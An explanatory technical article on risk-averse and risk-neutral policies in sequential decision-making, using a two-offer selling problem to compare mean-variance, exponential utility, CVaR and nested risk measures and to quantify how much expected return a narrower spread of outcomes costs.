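# Risk-averse and risk-neutral policies in sequential decisions: what a narrower spread of outcomes costs in expected performance

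## What makes a policy risk-neutral or risk-averse?

Risk aversion is the willingness to accept a lower average result in exchange for a more predictable one. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $40 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing is risk-averse, because the flip is worth $50 on average. A risk-neutral person considers only the average and takes the flip. The same distinction applies to decisions made in many steps, such as selling an asset before a deadline or scheduling a fleet of repair crews. The rule for acting at every step, called a policy, determines both the average result and how widely results vary around it. Such policies are studied in decision theory, in stochastic control (the mathematics of steering systems affected by chance), and in reinforcement learning, where computers learn them by trial and error.

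### Decisions in sequence

Sequential decisions are usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, which includes everything relevant to the future. The decision-maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The number of steps is the horizon. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state or the whole history.

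*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) describes a spacecraft that has 25 days to inspect up to four satellites besides the one where it starts. The state consists of the orbits, the satellites already visited, the ones that are currently dangerous to approach, and the time left. The action is the next satellite to visit. A safe inspection earns a reward equal to the satellite's value. A dangerous one earns 2.5 more than that value with probability 0.85 and loses 8 with probability 0.15. For a satellite worth 2.5, the dangerous inspection therefore has an average reward of 3.05, compared with 2.5 for a safe one. Each trip also uses up time, which limits later choices.

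The return is the total reward from one run of the problem, which the learning literature calls an episode. Even under a fixed policy it is a random quantity, since luck differs from run to run. Each policy therefore comes with an outcome distribution, and a few numbers describe it:

- The mean is the average return over very many runs.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the reward.
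- The distribution function F(r) is the probability that the return is at most r.
- A quantile reads that function backwards. The 10% quantile is the return that nine runs in ten exceed.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two actions can have the same expected return but very different risk profiles.

### The two-offer problem

A problem small enough to solve by hand illustrates all of this. A seller receives two offers in turn. Each is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The seller must take or refuse the first offer before seeing the second, and must accept the second if they refuse the first. The return is the offer the seller accepts.

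A policy here is a threshold t: take the first offer if it is at least t, and otherwise wait for the second. With probability 1 − t the first offer clears the threshold, and its average value is then (1 + t)/2. With probability t the seller moves on to the second offer, which averages 0.5. The mean return is therefore

m(t) = (1 − t)(1 + t)/2 + t/2 = (1 + t − t²)/2.

This curve peaks at t = 0.5, where the mean is 0.625. Thresholds of 0 and 1 both give a mean of 0.5, since the seller always takes the first offer or always takes the second. The best threshold is 0.5 because refusing the first offer yields 0.5 on average, so a seller who cares only about the mean should take any first offer above that and refuse any below it. No more elaborate rule can achieve a higher mean.

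The general version, with any number of offers, is the Cayley–Moser problem. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) traces it to Cayley, who posed a version with lottery tickets and solved it by working backwards from the last draw. For uniform offers, *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) gives the recursion μₙ = ½(1 + μₙ₋₁²), starting from μ₀ = 0, so μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0.625. μₙ is both the mean return with n offers still to come and the lowest offer worth taking at that point.

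The two-offer problem is also the smallest case of the assignment problem on which *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) tests a risk-averse learning method. Jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and each must immediately be assigned to one of the remaining workers. The reward is the job's value times the worker's weight. With two jobs and two workers of weight 0 and 1, assigning a job to the worker of weight 1 is the same as taking an offer.

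The mean squared return is (1 + t − t³)/3, which at t = 0.5 gives a variance of 0.068 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The distribution function is r/2 for returns below 0.5 and (3r − 1)/2 above. The seller therefore gets less than 0.5 in a quarter of all runs, when both offers are below 0.5. The 10% quantile is 0.2, the median is 0.67 and the 90% quantile is 0.93.

### Two kinds of policy and the price between them

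The threshold 0.5 is the risk-neutral policy in the two-offer problem because it maximises the mean return, regardless of its standard deviation of 0.26. A risk-averse policy comes from an objective that also penalises spread or bad outcomes, for instance by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Both labels describe the objective used to choose the policy. A risk-averse objective can still select the risk-neutral policy if no other policy reduces the spread enough to make up for its lower mean.

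In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, Yu and Shen (2023) built a problem in which risk-neutral and risk-averse policies favour different actions. The problem has ten states in a row, and both available actions move the process to the next state. One action gives a normally distributed reward with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 4, and the other gives a normally distributed reward with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. The riskier action's reward is negative about 27% of the time, while the steadier action's is practically never below 1.6. Yu and Shen trained five versions of one learning algorithm, giving weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to the average of the worst 5% of rewards and the remaining weight to the ordinary mean. The version with weight 0, which is risk-neutral, learned to favour the riskier action, and the other four learned to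 favour the steadier one.

A convenient measure of the tradeoff between mean return and risk is the exchange rate, which is the mean return lost divided by the standard deviation removed. It has no units because both quantities are in units of reward. For one step of this problem, the cautious policy gives up (2.5 − 2)/(4 − 0.1), or about 0.13, units of mean return for each unit of standard deviation removed.

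The exchange rate depends on how many steps it covers. If rewards are independent and undiscounted, always taking the riskier action over a full run of nine steps gives a total with mean 22.5 and standard deviation 12, while always taking the steadier one gives a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The means are nine times those for a single step, but the standard deviations are only three times as large, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The exchange rate for the whole run is therefore 4.5/11.7, or 0.38, three times the single-step figure. The riskier policy's total exceeds 18 in about 65% of runs, though it falls below 2.8 in one run in twenty. A planner who judged risk one step at a time would greatly underestimate how much expected reward the steadier policy gives up over the run for each unit of standard deviation it removes.

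An exchange rate between two policies can look bad simply because one of them is wasteful. In the two-offer problem the mean is symmetric around t = 0.5, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 both yield 0.62, but the standard deviation is 0.247 for the lower threshold and 0.277 for the higher. A seller with the higher threshold turns down decent offers for an unseen one, which adds risk without raising the mean. Every threshold between 0.5 and 1 has a counterpart equally far below 0.5 with the same mean and a smaller spread. A risk-averse seller should therefore consider only thresholds below 0.5, where accepting a slightly lower mean can narrow the spread.

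Excluding such wasteful policies leaves the efficient frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy has a higher mean at equal or lower variance. The idea comes from Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, and several groups have applied it to sequential problems. *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization* (Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines the frontier using the variance of the total reward over an episode, which is the sense that matters here. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead uses a long-run variance, which measures how much rewards fluctuate around their long-run average in a process that never ends. A policy can have low variance in one sense and high variance in the other, so the two frontiers are not interchangeable.

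In most problems of practical size, nobody can compute the frontier exactly. It can be computed for Abdin's test missions because each allows only 4 to 24 possible visiting orders, and a computer can check them all. When checking every option isn't feasible, an experiment compares two learned policies, either of which may lie below the frontier. The measured loss in expected performance for a given reduction in spread then reflects both the true trade-off and the shortcomings of the learning.

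### Other things that researchers call variance

Papers on learned policies use "variance" for at least three quantities. A risk-averse policy is meant to reduce only one of them, the spread of the return across episodes.

The spread of returns across repeated runs of one fixed policy is different from the variation between training runs. Learning algorithms make random choices determined by a number called the seed, so training twice with different seeds gives two different policies, whose mean returns may differ. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures these two kinds of variability separately. It also measures a third kind, which is how much performance fluctuates during a single training run.

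A policy's return can vary much more from mission to mission than its mean return varies between training runs. In Abdin's satellite study, the risk-neutral policy's return has a variance of 42.3 over 4,000 test missions, which is a standard deviation of about 6.5. Across three training seeds, the mean return has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. Testing on more missions would give a more precise estimate of the mean, but it would not reduce the variation between missions.

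*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of software agents, found the opposite pattern. Re-evaluating the same trained model gave exactly the same score, but models from separate training runs scored differently. Most of that variation was either due to the data each run had drawn or left unexplained. Differences between runs can also be large enough to mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant.

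Variation between seeds limits how precisely an experiment can measure how much expected performance risk aversion loses. The number of seeds needed to confirm a difference in means grows with the square of the seed-to-seed standard deviation and shrinks with the square of the difference. At the variation that *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports, confirming a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds, and a gain of two points takes about a hundred. Using the standard deviation over episodes in this calculation would give a meaningless answer. If each policy is trained only once, a small loss of mean performance may be due to the seed as much as the objective.

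Noise in gradient estimates is also distinct from the spread of a policy's outcomes. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters so that the mean return rises fastest. The estimate is noisy because it comes from sampled episodes. A standard remedy is to subtract a fixed number, the baseline, from every return before computing the estimate. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* why this does not change the expected gradient. Each return is multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, which averages zero under the policy, so a constant times that gradient also averages zero.

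Suppose a policy picks between rewards of 10 and 11 with equal probability, and a single parameter, the log-odds of picking 11, controls the choice. The gradient estimate is the reward times +0.5 when the policy picks 11 and times −0.5 when it picks 10. Without a baseline, the estimate is either 5.5 or −5, which averages 0.25 but is almost all noise. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward makes the estimate 0.25 every time. This removes the noise without changing the rewards, their spread or the best policy.

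So this reduction in variance doesn't lower the mean return or make outcomes more predictable. Some other ways of reducing noise can lower the mean. When the samples come from a slightly different policy than the one in training, algorithms reweight them to correct for the mismatch, and a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. Capping the weights reduces this noise but, as Han and Hu note, also introduces bias. The updates then no longer follow the exact gradient, and the resulting policy may have a lower mean return without a narrower spread of outcomes.

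## How is aversion to risk written into the objective?

Researchers use several formulas to penalise spread or bad outcomes. In the two-offer problem, the risk-neutral threshold is 0.5, and the risk-averse objectives below lower it to between 0.25 and 0.47, depending on the formula.

### Mean minus variance

The most common objective is the mean return minus a multiple of its variance:

E[G] − λ Var[G],

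where G is the return and λ is the variance weight. A weight of zero gives the risk-neutral objective.

The formulas for the mean and the mean squared return in the two-offer problem give the best threshold for any λ. For λ = 1, setting the objective's derivative to zero gives t³ − t²/2 − 3t/2 + 2/3 = 0. The only root between 0 and 1 is 0.436, so the seller accepts somewhat lower first offers than a risk-neutral seller would.

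The meaning of λ depends on the units of reward. If the seller counts in cents instead of dollars, the mean grows by a factor of 100 and the variance by a factor of 10,000, so the same λ represents a hundred times as much risk aversion. Rescaling the rewards can therefore change which policy is best, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*. Variance also counts unusually good outcomes as risk.

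Variance can't be added up step by step the way a mean can, because it depends on how the whole return compares with its own average. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, describe a partial way around this. A policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance also maximises the mean of G − bG² for some number b. For the seller with λ = 1, b is about 0.445. But b depends on the mean return of the best policy, which nobody knows before solving the problem.

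### Variance of the total or variance per step

Some methods penalise the variance of the per-step reward instead of the variance of the return. If R is the reward at a randomly chosen step of a run, the objective is the mean return minus a multiple of Var[R]. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the two objectives. The per-step version is easier to optimise.

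*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) introduced the per-step version and proved that a low per-step variance guarantees a low variance of the total. Over T steps without discounting, the variance of the total is at most T² times the per-step variance. A low variance of the total doesn't guarantee a low per-step variance, however. Suppose a buyer guarantees our seller 0.6 for an immediate sale. The rewards are 0.6 and then 0, so the total has no variance, but the per-step variance is 0.09.

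*An Alternative to Variance* (2023) objects mainly that per-step variance, the variance of individual rewards, can reflect differences between rewards that have nothing to do with risk. When nothing in a problem is random, the return has zero variance, but the per-step variance is positive unless every reward is the same. Adding a fixed bonus for reaching a goal also changes the per-step variance without making the outcome any less certain.

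Penalising per-step variance is useful when people care about individual rewards as well as their total. In an example from *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, one action leads to a slightly higher return but includes a reward of −10 along the way. The return has zero variance, so a mean–variance objective favours that action however small the gain, while a per-step penalty can rule it out.

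Cacciamani and colleagues argue that per-step variance penalises the wrong thing when uneven rewards are normal, though they agree that banks care when profits and losses arrive, because of financing and budgeting. A trader selling a large holding expects the biggest losses early, when most of it is still unsold, and shouldn't distort the sale to even them out. Their alternative compares each reward with the average for its own step, so over a fixed number of steps, a fully predictable sequence of rewards carries no risk, however uneven it is.

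### Exponential utility

Exponential utility replaces the mean with

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θG)],

where θ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, explain this number as a certainty equivalent: the guaranteed amount that the decision-maker would accept in place of the random return. Low returns dominate it because exp(−θG) grows quickly as G falls.

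For small θ the formula expands into

E[G] − (θ/2) Var[G] + terms of order θ² and higher,

so mild exponential utility is nearly the same as mean minus variance with λ = θ/2. When the return is normally distributed, the higher terms vanish. Udovichenko and colleagues use this in a trading problem where price changes are independent and normal, with mean μ and variance σ². Holding a shares for one step has a certainty equivalent of aμ − θa²σ²/2, which is highest at a = μ/(θσ²). A trader who is twice as risk-averse holds half as many shares.

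Smith and Chapman (2021) caution in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* that the mean–variance reading holds only under limited conditions. For the seller's second offer, which is uniform between 0 and 1, the approximation is close at θ = 1, giving 0.458 when the true certainty equivalent is 0.459. At θ = 10 it is far too low, giving 0.083 when the true value is 0.230.

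Exponential utility is attractive mainly because it can be applied one step at a time. A decision-maker can replace everything after the next step with its certainty equivalent, then take the certainty equivalent of the result, and get the same answer as from evaluating the whole return at once. The decision-maker can therefore compute the best policy backwards from the last step, as in the risk-neutral case.

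*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) shows how θ changes behaviour. Its risk parameter has the opposite sign to θ, so negative values mean risk aversion. In one test, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid next to a cliff. The penalty is 1 for each move and 10 for falling, and with probability 0.2 the agent slips to a random neighbouring square. Risk-averse agents took longer paths away from the cliff, while risk-seeking agents walked along its edge. With the parameter close to zero, agents learned the risk-neutral route. Granados and Pacheco also trained simulated robots whose rewards became noisy in part of the space. The risk-averse policies mostly avoided that part and achieved mean returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods.

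### Averages over bad outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible outcome. For the risk-neutral seller, sale prices in the worst tenth of runs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so the 10% CVaR is 0.1. The 50% CVaR is 0.417.

An equivalent formula is

CVaR = max over η of { η − E[max(0, η − G)]/α }.

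The best η is the α-quantile of the return. Outcomes above it don't affect the score, so two policies with the same worst half tie at α = 0.5 even if one has a much better upper half. Yu and Shen avoided this by mixing CVaR with the mean. In a worked example by Smith and Chapman, no controller setting is best for more than one value of α.

Mean–semideviation subtracts the average shortfall below the mean:

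E[G] − c E[max(0, E[G] − G)], with c between 0 and 1.

A penalty on the average shortfall below the mean in effect also penalizes spread above it. Deviations above and below the mean always balance, so the average shortfall is exactly half the average absolute deviation. Luo and colleagues instead use the square root of the average squared shortfall, which weights large shortfalls more heavily.

CVaR and mean–semideviation both belong to the class of coherent risk measures. For rewards, a measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

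- If one return is at least as high as another in every case, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a guaranteed amount to the return adds the same amount to the score.
- Doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- A blend of two returns scores at least the corresponding blend of their scores, so diversifying never hurts.

Exponential utility meets all of these conditions except the doubling condition. Mean minus variance also fails the doubling condition, and it can fail the first. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so with λ = 1 it scores −8, while having no ticket scores 0.

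### Nine penalties compared

Variance is one of several measures of spread that an objective can subtract from the mean. Luo and colleagues trained policies with nine of them. One was CVaR deviation, the gap between the mean and CVaR. Subtracting λ times this gap from the mean gives (1 − λ) times the mean plus λ times CVaR, the mixture that Yu and Shen used. Another was Gini deviation, half the expected gap between two independent outcomes.

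Luo and colleagues' simplest test was a maze in which each move has a reward of −1. One square on the shortest route has a random reward that also averages −1, and a slightly longer route avoids it. Every measure except variance and semivariance (the average squared shortfall) led to policies that took the longer route, though some were less reliable when the random reward had a different distribution. For instance, learning with the inter-quantile range (the distance between a high and a low quantile) slowed when they placed extreme rewards beyond those quantiles, because such outcomes don't affect the penalty.

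In a harder test, policies had to land a simulated spacecraft, and landing on the right side added noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the reward. Policies trained with CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean absolute deviation or the square-root semideviation landed on the left more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for policies trained with standard deviation.

These results mostly show which penalties are easy to learn with. Variance and standard deviation rank policies with equal means identically, yet the standard deviation worked better in the maze. Squared returns make the variance gradient very noisy, and dividing by the standard deviation reduces that noise somewhat. The poor results for variance therefore don't show that it describes people's preferences badly.

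### Judging risk at every stage

All of the measures so far can apply to the total return, judged once before the run begins. A nested risk measure instead applies at every stage to the value of what follows. If x is the current state, a an action, r(x, a) its reward and X′ the random next state, the value of being in x at stage h is

V_h(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + ρ(V_{h+1}(X′)) },

where ρ is a one-step measure such as CVaR. The calculation starts at the last stage, where the value is just the final reward, and works backwards. If ρ is the mean, this is the standard method for finding a risk-neutral policy.

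The reason for nesting is time consistency, which Ruszczyński and Zhang define by comparing two streams of rewards. If both give the same reward today, and the first scores at least as well as the second from tomorrow on, whatever happens in between, then a time-consistent measure must score the first at least as well today. Ruszczyński had already proved that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form.

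Measures of the total return usually lack this property. Suppose the seller wants the highest possible average over the worst half of all runs. For thresholds t up to 0.7, that average is (t + ½)²/(1 + t) − t², which peaks at t = 0.44, so the seller plans to refuse a first offer of 0.3. But the worst half of second offers average only 0.25, so a seller who receives the 0.3 and applies the same measure to what remains would accept it. The seller departs from the plan despite having learned nothing unexpected and still caring about the worst half.

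The two answers differ because the worst half covers different outcomes depending on when it is measured. Before the run, it is the half of all runs that end with a price below about 0.65. About 65% of second offers are that low, so the plan gives weight to many fairly ordinary offers. Once the first offer arrives, the worst half contains only second offers below 0.5.

One can optimise the CVaR of the total by enlarging the state, for example to include the reward collected so far. Smith and Chapman note that the resulting policy is sometimes called a pre-commitment policy. It is the best policy as judged at the start, and the decision-maker has to stick to it.

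Nesting removes the conflict, but the resulting policy can do worse on the original measure than a risk-neutral one. Under nested CVaR of the worst half, the seller's threshold is 0.25. The worst half of outcomes over whole runs then averages 0.388, compared with 0.417 for the risk-neutral seller.

Nesting also makes penalties add up faster. In a normal distribution, the worst half of outcomes averages about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Over nine steps, the riskier action in Yu and Shen's problem has a total standard deviation of 12, so CVaR of the total is about 9.6 below the mean. Nested CVaR subtracts about 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 at each step, for a total of about 28.7. The same α can therefore produce much stronger aversion in a nested objective, and the difference grows with the horizon. The mean and exponential utility are exceptions because nesting them gives the same value as applying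 them to the total.

### The worse of two draws

Nested measures are hard to learn from samples because most of them are nonlinear in the probabilities. For example, the average shortfall of the second offer is 1/8, but a program that draws many pairs of offers, computes the average shortfall within each pair and averages the results will arrive at 1/12. Drawing more pairs won't help, because the estimate from each pair is too low on average.

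Mini-batch risk measures avoid the problem by making the small sample part of the definition. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* (2023) defines such a measure by drawing N possible next states, applying a base risk measure to their values, and averaging the result over all possible draws. The paper proves that the new measure satisfies the conditions for coherence if the base measure does.

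The simplest useful case takes the worse of two draws. For any two numbers,

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the same random value X, taking the mean of both sides gives

E[min(X₁, X₂)] = E[X] − ½ E|X₁ − X₂|.

The expected value of the worse of two draws is the mean minus the Gini deviation, which is half the expected gap between the draws and is the measure Luo and colleagues tested. Ruszczyński and Zhang weight this expected value by ϰ and the ordinary mean by 1 − ϰ, which gives the mean minus ϰ times the Gini deviation.

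The same measure can also be written as an ordinary mean under a more pessimistic distribution. Let F be the distribution function of X. Both draws exceed r with probability (1 − F)², so the worse one is at most r with probability 1 − (1 − F)² = 2F − F². Mixing this with F gives

(1 − ϰ)F + ϰ(2F − F²) = F + ϰF(1 − F).

This gives low outcomes more weight than they have in the ordinary mean. The multiplier on an outcome's usual weight falls steadily from 1 + ϰ for the worst outcome to 1 − ϰ for the best, so at ϰ = 0.5 it falls from 1.5 to 0.5. CVaR of the worst half instead doubles the weight of every outcome in the lower half and gives the rest zero weight.

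Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, show that this measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at all levels. They also show that larger batches make it more risk-averse, and that it approaches the worst possible outcome as N grows. For every ϰ between 0 and 1, the two-draw measure is consistent with second-order stochastic dominance, which means that if every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility finds one distribution at least as good as another, the measure never ranks the first below the second.

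Two samples are enough to learn this measure without bias because it is itself the average of a function of two samples. To evaluate an action, a program simulates two next states from the same starting point, looks up the current value estimate for each, and computes

(1 − ϰ)(v₁ + v₂)/2 + ϰ min(v₁, v₂).

A single pair gives a noisy estimate of the measure, but if the value estimates are held fixed, the average over pairs equals the measure exactly. If the rewards are also random, v₁ and v₂ include them. The program then continues the run from one of the two states, chosen at random. The method needs a simulator or another source of a second sample, because a robot acting in the real world observes only one result of each action.

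Ruszczyński and Zhang explain that, for CVaR, a program can solve the sampling problem by treating η in the CVaR formula as part of the action. For a fixed η, the rest of the formula is an ordinary mean, so one sample is enough. However, adding η to the action means the program has to search over more choices.

### Thresholds in the two-offer problem

Under a nested measure, the seller's threshold is the risk-adjusted value of the second offer, because the first offer is already certain when the seller decides. The second offer has a mean of 1/2, and the worse of two such offers averages 1/3. With ϰ = 0.5, the two-draw measure gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12. CVaR of the worst half gives 1/4, the average of offers between 0 and 1/2. Mean–semideviation subtracts c/8 from 1/2, which gives 3/8 at c = 1 and 7/16 at c = 0.5.

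The table compares these with the best threshold when the same measure applies to the whole return and the seller commits in advance. All values were calculated for this example.

| Objective | Threshold, nested | Threshold, whole return |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 1 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | 0.417 | 0.436 |
| Two-draw measure, ϰ = 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.465 |
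| Mean–semideviation, c = 1 | 0.375 | 0.454 |
| CVaR of the worst half | 0.250 | 0.440 |

The choice between nesting and judging the total can matter more than the choice of measure. When the seller commits in advance, all five risk-averse thresholds lie between 0.436 and 0.465. With nesting, they range from 0.25 to 0.459. Variance and the two-draw measure happen to match in the nested column only because of the uniform distribution and these weights.

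With more offers, the nested calculation repeats. Suppose a third offer comes before the other two. If the seller refuses it, what follows is worth the next offer or 5/12, whichever is higher. The mean of that under the pessimistic distribution F + ½F(1 − F) is 0.535, so the seller should accept anything above 0.535, compared with 0.625 for a risk-neutral seller. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove the general version for their assignment problem. If rewards aren't random once the job's value is known, the best policy under the nested two-draw measure is the risk-neutral policy for job values with distribution F + ϰF(1 − F).

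## How much mean must be given up for a narrower spread?

Every risk-averse objective in the table above lowers the seller's threshold, and any threshold other than 0.5 gives a lower mean return. For the objective of mean minus variance, a few lines of algebra give an upper bound on that loss, provided the policy maximizes that objective.

### A ceiling on the loss

Suppose a risk-neutral policy has mean return m₀ and variance v₀, and the best policy for mean minus λ times variance has mean m and variance v. The risk-averse policy must score at least as well as the risk-neutral one on its own objective:

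m − λv ≥ m₀ − λv₀.

Rearranging gives

m₀ − m ≤ λ(v₀ − v).

So the mean lost is at most λ times the variance removed. For λ = 1, the seller's best threshold is 0.436. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.436 removes 0.0047 of variance, so the mean can fall by at most 0.0047. It actually falls by 0.0020.

The ceiling also limits the exchange rate. If s₀ and s are the two standard deviations, then v₀ − v = (s₀ − s)(s₀ + s), so the exchange rate is at most λ(s₀ + s). For the seller with λ = 1, this limit is 0.51 and the actual rate is 0.22.

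The ceiling holds for any policy that scores at least as well as the risk-neutral policy on the risk-averse objective, not only for the best one. If a policy exceeds the ceiling, even a risk-averse decision-maker would do better with the risk-neutral policy.

A similar comparison shows what happens as λ rises. Take two weights, λ₁ < λ₂, and the best policy for each. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own weight:

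m₁ − λ₁v₁ ≥ m₂ − λ₁v₂

m₂ − λ₂v₂ ≥ m₁ − λ₂v₁.

Adding these two inequalities cancels the means and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0, so v₂ ≤ v₁. The upper inequality then gives m₁ − m₂ ≥ λ₁(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0. So neither the mean nor the variance increases as λ rises.

The two inequalities also show that raising λ from λ₁ to λ₂ lowers the mean by at least λ₁ and at most λ₂ units for each unit of variance removed. λ is therefore the rate at which mean is given up for lower variance, and as λ rises, the reductions in variance that give up the least mean per unit come first.

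These proofs use no special property of variance, so they also work for the Gini deviation, CVaR deviation or per-step variance, as long as the objective is the mean minus a weight times a fixed penalty. They don't carry over to nested measures, because the penalty at an early stage depends on later values that change with the mixing weight.

The proofs assume that a best policy exists. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) proves that one does when there are finitely many states, actions and steps. In that setting there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, though its choices may have to depend on the rewards collected so far.

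### Why the first reduction is cheap

Suppose the seller lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5 − d. The outcome changes only when the first offer falls between those two values, which has probability d. In those runs the seller accepts the offer instead of waiting for one that averages 0.5, and loses d/2 on average. The mean return therefore falls by d × d/2 = d²/2.

In the same runs, the seller takes a guaranteed amount close to 0.5 instead of an unseen second offer, whose variance is 1/12. For small d, this cuts the variance of the return by about d/12.

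Lowering the threshold by 0.01 reduces mean return by 0.00005 and variance by about 0.0008. Lowering it by 0.1 gives up a hundred times as much mean return but removes only about eight times as much variance.

The same reasoning applies whenever a policy depends smoothly on an adjustable number. At the risk-neutral optimum the mean is flat, since otherwise a small adjustment would raise it. A shift of size δ therefore lowers the mean by about cδ², for some constant c. The variance usually isn't flat there, so a shift in the right direction lowers it by about gδ, for some constant g. For a small weight λ, the best shift is λg/(2c), which lowers the mean by λ²g²/(4c) and the variance by λg²/(2c). The loss in mean is thus about half the ceiling. For the seller with λ = 1, it is 43% of the ceiling.

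Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, establish a general version of this result for robust optimisation. A robust decision still does reasonably well if the true probabilities differ somewhat from those estimated from data. When the reward is a concave function of the decision, a small amount of robustness reduces the variance of the reward significantly, while the effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller, measured in powers of the amount of robustness (as with d and d² above) rather than factors of ten.

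Robustness and low variance go together because a decision with widely varying rewards is more sensitive to errors in the probabilities. *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018) shows that a large class of robust problems is essentially equivalent to maximising the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Both papers concern a single decision based on a sample of data. The flatness of the mean is just as useful in a problem with many steps, if the policy can change smoothly.

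Even when choices are continuous, the first small reduction in spread can lower the mean by more than a negligible amount. Suppose an investor can put any share of their wealth, up to all of it, into a risky asset that earns 0.05 more than a safe one on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The risk-neutral choice is to put everything into the risky asset. The mean is still rising at that point and would increase further if the investor could borrow to buy more. Every reduction in the share lowers the mean and the standard deviation in proportion, so from the start the investor gives up 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 units of mean for each unit of standard deviation removed.

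The argument also fails if the variance is flat at the risk-neutral optimum, for instance because the policy doesn't affect most of the randomness.

### How the price rises in the two-offer problem

The table below shows what the seller gives up at lower thresholds. All values were calculated for this example, and losses and reductions are relative to the risk-neutral threshold of 0.5.

| Threshold | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean lost | Standard deviation removed | Exchange rate |
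|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6250 | 0.2602 | – | – | – |
| 0.45 | 0.6238 | 0.2528 | 0.0013 | 0.0074 | 0.17 |
| 5/12 | 0.6215 | 0.2486 | 0.0035 | 0.0116 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.6138 | 0.2429 | 0.0113 | 0.0173 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.6050 | 0.2415 | 0.0200 | 0.0187 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.5938 | 0.2427 | 0.0313 | 0.0175 | 1.79 |

A threshold of 5/12, which the nested two-draw measure selects at ϰ = 0.5, lowers the mean by less than 0.6% and the standard deviation by about 4.5%. Lowering the threshold from 5/12 to 0.30 reduces the mean by another 0.0165 but the standard deviation by only another 0.0072. This second change gives up 2.3 units of mean for each unit of standard deviation removed, nearly eight times the rate for the first.

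The standard deviation is lowest at a threshold just under 0.30. Below that, the seller starts accepting offers so far beneath the average sale price that they widen the spread. A threshold of 0.25 therefore gives a lower mean and a higher standard deviation than 0.30, yet a seller using nested CVaR of the worst half would choose it. A seller with that objective cares about something other than variance. For a seller concerned with variance, part of the reduction in the mean would do nothing to narrow the spread.

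Once the penalty weight λ exceeds 9, the seller's best policy is no longer a threshold, because it also refuses first offers very close to 1. Such an offer is so far above the average that accepting it adds more to the variance penalty than to the mean. As λ grows without limit, the range of first offers the seller should accept narrows to between 0.21 and 0.79. The standard deviation then falls to 0.226, but the mean falls to 0.5, the same as always taking the first offer.

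### When there are only finitely many policies

A problem with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many policies that don't randomise, and one of them is always best. So if the mean falls at all, it falls by some minimum amount or more.

The baseline is the policy with the least variance among those with the highest mean. A policy whose mean is lower by g and whose variance is lower by w becomes preferable to it only when λ exceeds g/w. If λ is below the smallest of these ratios, the penalty only breaks ties among the policies with the highest mean, so any reduction in variance is achieved without lowering the mean.

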